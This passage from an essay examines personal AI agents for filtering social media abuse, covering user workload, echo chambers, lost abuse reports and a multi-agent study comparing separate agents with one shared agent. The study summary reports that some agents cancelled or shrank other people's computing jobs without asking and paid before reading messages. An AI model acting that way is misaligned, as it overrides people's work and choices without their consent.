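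The 24 social media users interviewed for *Personalizing Content Moderation on Social Media* were divided too. Many were willing to spend time on settings, partly because they didn't expect a company in another culture to know what offended them. Others came home tired and didn't want another task. One complained of "designing or customizing or engineering" for free when social media is "supposed to be fun". Two said their choices would be valuable training data and the platform should pay for them.

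Some interviewees preferred to see the abuse. One who had received rape threats didn't want a filter to hide threatening posts, because those could be signs of danger offline. Most of the group thought platforms should at least remove the worst material, and two mentioned people who can't be expected to configure a filter, such as children. The researchers agree that personal tools don't excuse platforms from moderating. They warn that putting the whole burden on users could widen the gap between people who can and can't set up such tools.

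A language model reduces this work, but the user still has to check samples of the quarantine folder, read alerts, and approve blocks and reports. If a million people each spent three hours on their filters, about the time each creator gave to the Puffin study, the total would be roughly 1,700 years of full-time work. Ready-made settings would save much of that time, but if a platform removes a threat once, no user has to deal with it.

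### Sealed-off audiences

According to Hogg and colleagues, the most common criticism of middleware is that it would divide people into groups that see different versions of the world. People might choose feeds that confirm their beliefs, and conspiracy theorists could have their own feed.

This is a smaller worry for a filter that hides insults sent to one person than for a service that chooses all her news. If the reporter's agent keeps angry criticism, as she asked, she will still hear from people who disagree with her. But a tool that filters abuse can easily end up filtering political views too, and several of Bluesky's most popular blocklists are political. One interviewee already found her feed "too much of an echo chamber" and expected a filter to make it worse.

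The greater danger to the reporter may come from other people's filters. Suppose a rumour spreads that she invented a witness. If the platform labels the rumour false, everyone who sees it sees the label, whereas an outside fact-checker's label reaches only its subscribers, and people who distrust fact-checkers are unlikely to subscribe.

Hogg and colleagues suggest measuring whether each tool helps to connect people across political divides or drives them apart. Tools that scored badly could carry a warning or, in extreme cases, lose their certification. They acknowledge that it is difficult to settle who would decide. A body that could ban a filter for being divisive would have a good deal of power over political speech.

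### If millions of people used such agents

Zuckerman and Brickman write that one person's use of middleware usually neither helps nor harms other users. That is plausible while few people use middleware, but three side effects could matter if millions do.

**Fewer reports.** People can't report abuse they don't see. Nobody seems to have measured this effect, but three of the 24 interviewees felt a duty to look out for bad posts and flag them for everyone's sake. If n people see a post and each reports it with probability r, the chance that the platform receives at least one report is

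1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

Suppose that r, the chance that a person who sees a threat reports it, is 0.5%. If 1,000 people would normally see the threat, there is a 99% chance that at least one of them reports it. If agents hide it from 80% of them without reporting it, the chance falls to 63%. For a post with an audience of 100, it falls from 39% to 10%. A post with 10,000 readers will almost certainly be reported either way, so the loss is greatest for abuse in small groups and private messages. The actual loss could be larger than these figures suggest, because the people who don't use a filter may be those whom abuse bothers least.

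Agents could make up for this by telling the platform that they had hidden a post, without accusing anyone of breaking a rule. The platform could then have a person check posts that many agents had hidden. It shouldn't remove them automatically, because thousands of agents built on the same model will make the same mistakes, for instance about dialect, and because abusers could send false signals from fake accounts.

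An agent hides abuse only from its own user, so other people still see it. Wide adoption would reduce this harm somewhat, because an insult would reach fewer readers if most of them had filters, but it would do little about the harm from a published home address.

Personal tools could lead platforms to moderate less, because a company could answer complaints about abuse by telling people to adjust their filters. Jhaver and Zhang suggest a mild version of this, in which platforms remove less borderline content and give users better tools instead. *Personalizing Content Moderation on Social Media* treats the same possibility as a gain for free speech. There seems to be no evidence that personal tools have caused a platform to moderate less. Zuckerman and Brickman observe that Meta has become more permissive, but it did so when few people used outside filters, so other causes must have been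 enough.

Filters might also weaken a platform's reasons to moderate. Two of the interviewees had stopped using Twitter because they saw too much harmful content. With good filters they might have stayed, and Twitter would have had less to lose from the abuse. But the experiment on removing toxic posts mentioned earlier suggests that filters could cost platforms money. Nobody knows which effect would be larger, and that is a good reason to keep platforms' existing duties in place under any law that opens them to outside tools.

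### One agent for each person, or one for everyone?

Agents that each serve their own user well can still produce a bad result for the group. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, tested this in 77 scenarios in which several people's requests competed for something limited. In some runs each person had a separate agent, and the agents could usually send each other messages. In others a single agent served everyone. The table gives average results for Claude Opus 5:

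| What people shared | Measure of success | Separate agents that could communicate | One agent for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| An overnight computing budget | Value of finished work, as a share of the best possible | 30% | 64% |
| A queue for adding code to a release | Value of the code added, as a share of the best possible | 81% | 92% |
| A full clinic calendar | Urgent patients seen in time, with displaced patients rebooked | 70.5% | 84.3% |

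In a fourth setting, groups ordered food or booked trips together, and one member had a special request. Across the models tested, the single agent met that request about twice as often as the separate agents did.

The separate agents failed in several ways. As groups sharing the computing budget grew from 4 to 16 people, the proportion of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%. Models from OpenAI and Alibaba often cancelled or shrank other people's jobs without asking. In the group orders, agents often paid before reading a message about the special request.

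None of the settings involved abuse. The results don't apply to hiding messages, because when the reporter's agent hides an insult, it doesn't use up anything that another person's agent needs.

Reporting is different because users share the moderators' time. Suppose 10,000 agents each file 20 reports in a day, all marked urgent, and the platform's moderators can read 50,000. If they read them in random order, a report that someone has posted the user's home address has only a one in four chance of being read that day. Each agent has done what its user wanted, but many of the worst cases wait while moderators read thousands of reports about insults.

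Evidence of abuse may also be spread among many people. A stalker might send one odd message to each of 50 journalists. Each journalist's agent would see only one message, while the platform could see all 50. The clinic scenarios included a similar problem, since in half of them the facts about a patient arrived in several calls. Sharing the facts wasn't always enough. In 80% of the cases where Opus 5's separate agents failed one of these patients, one agent had all the facts by the end, but the patient still had no timely appointment.

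Paliskara and colleagues found ways to close the gap, though a different one worked in each setting. In the clinic, they told every agent to insist on a same-day visit, act on information from other callers and book before ending the call. This raised Opus 5's success rate to 95.3%, above the single agent's. In the group orders, blocking payment until the agent had read its messages helped. With the computing budget, adding an agent to direct the others worked.

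These results suggest that protective agents need some shared way to set priorities. They don't show that platforms should do all the moderating, because the single agent in the experiments, unlike a social media company, had no advertisers and no interests of its own. An independent service could collect the agents' reports, combine the 50 messages from the stalker into one case, and put reports of published addresses and credible threats first. Women, Action, and the Media did a small version of this by hand for Twitter in 2014. Such a service would need outside checks and a way to appeal, because it would have some of the concentrated power that Fukuyama's group wanted to break up.
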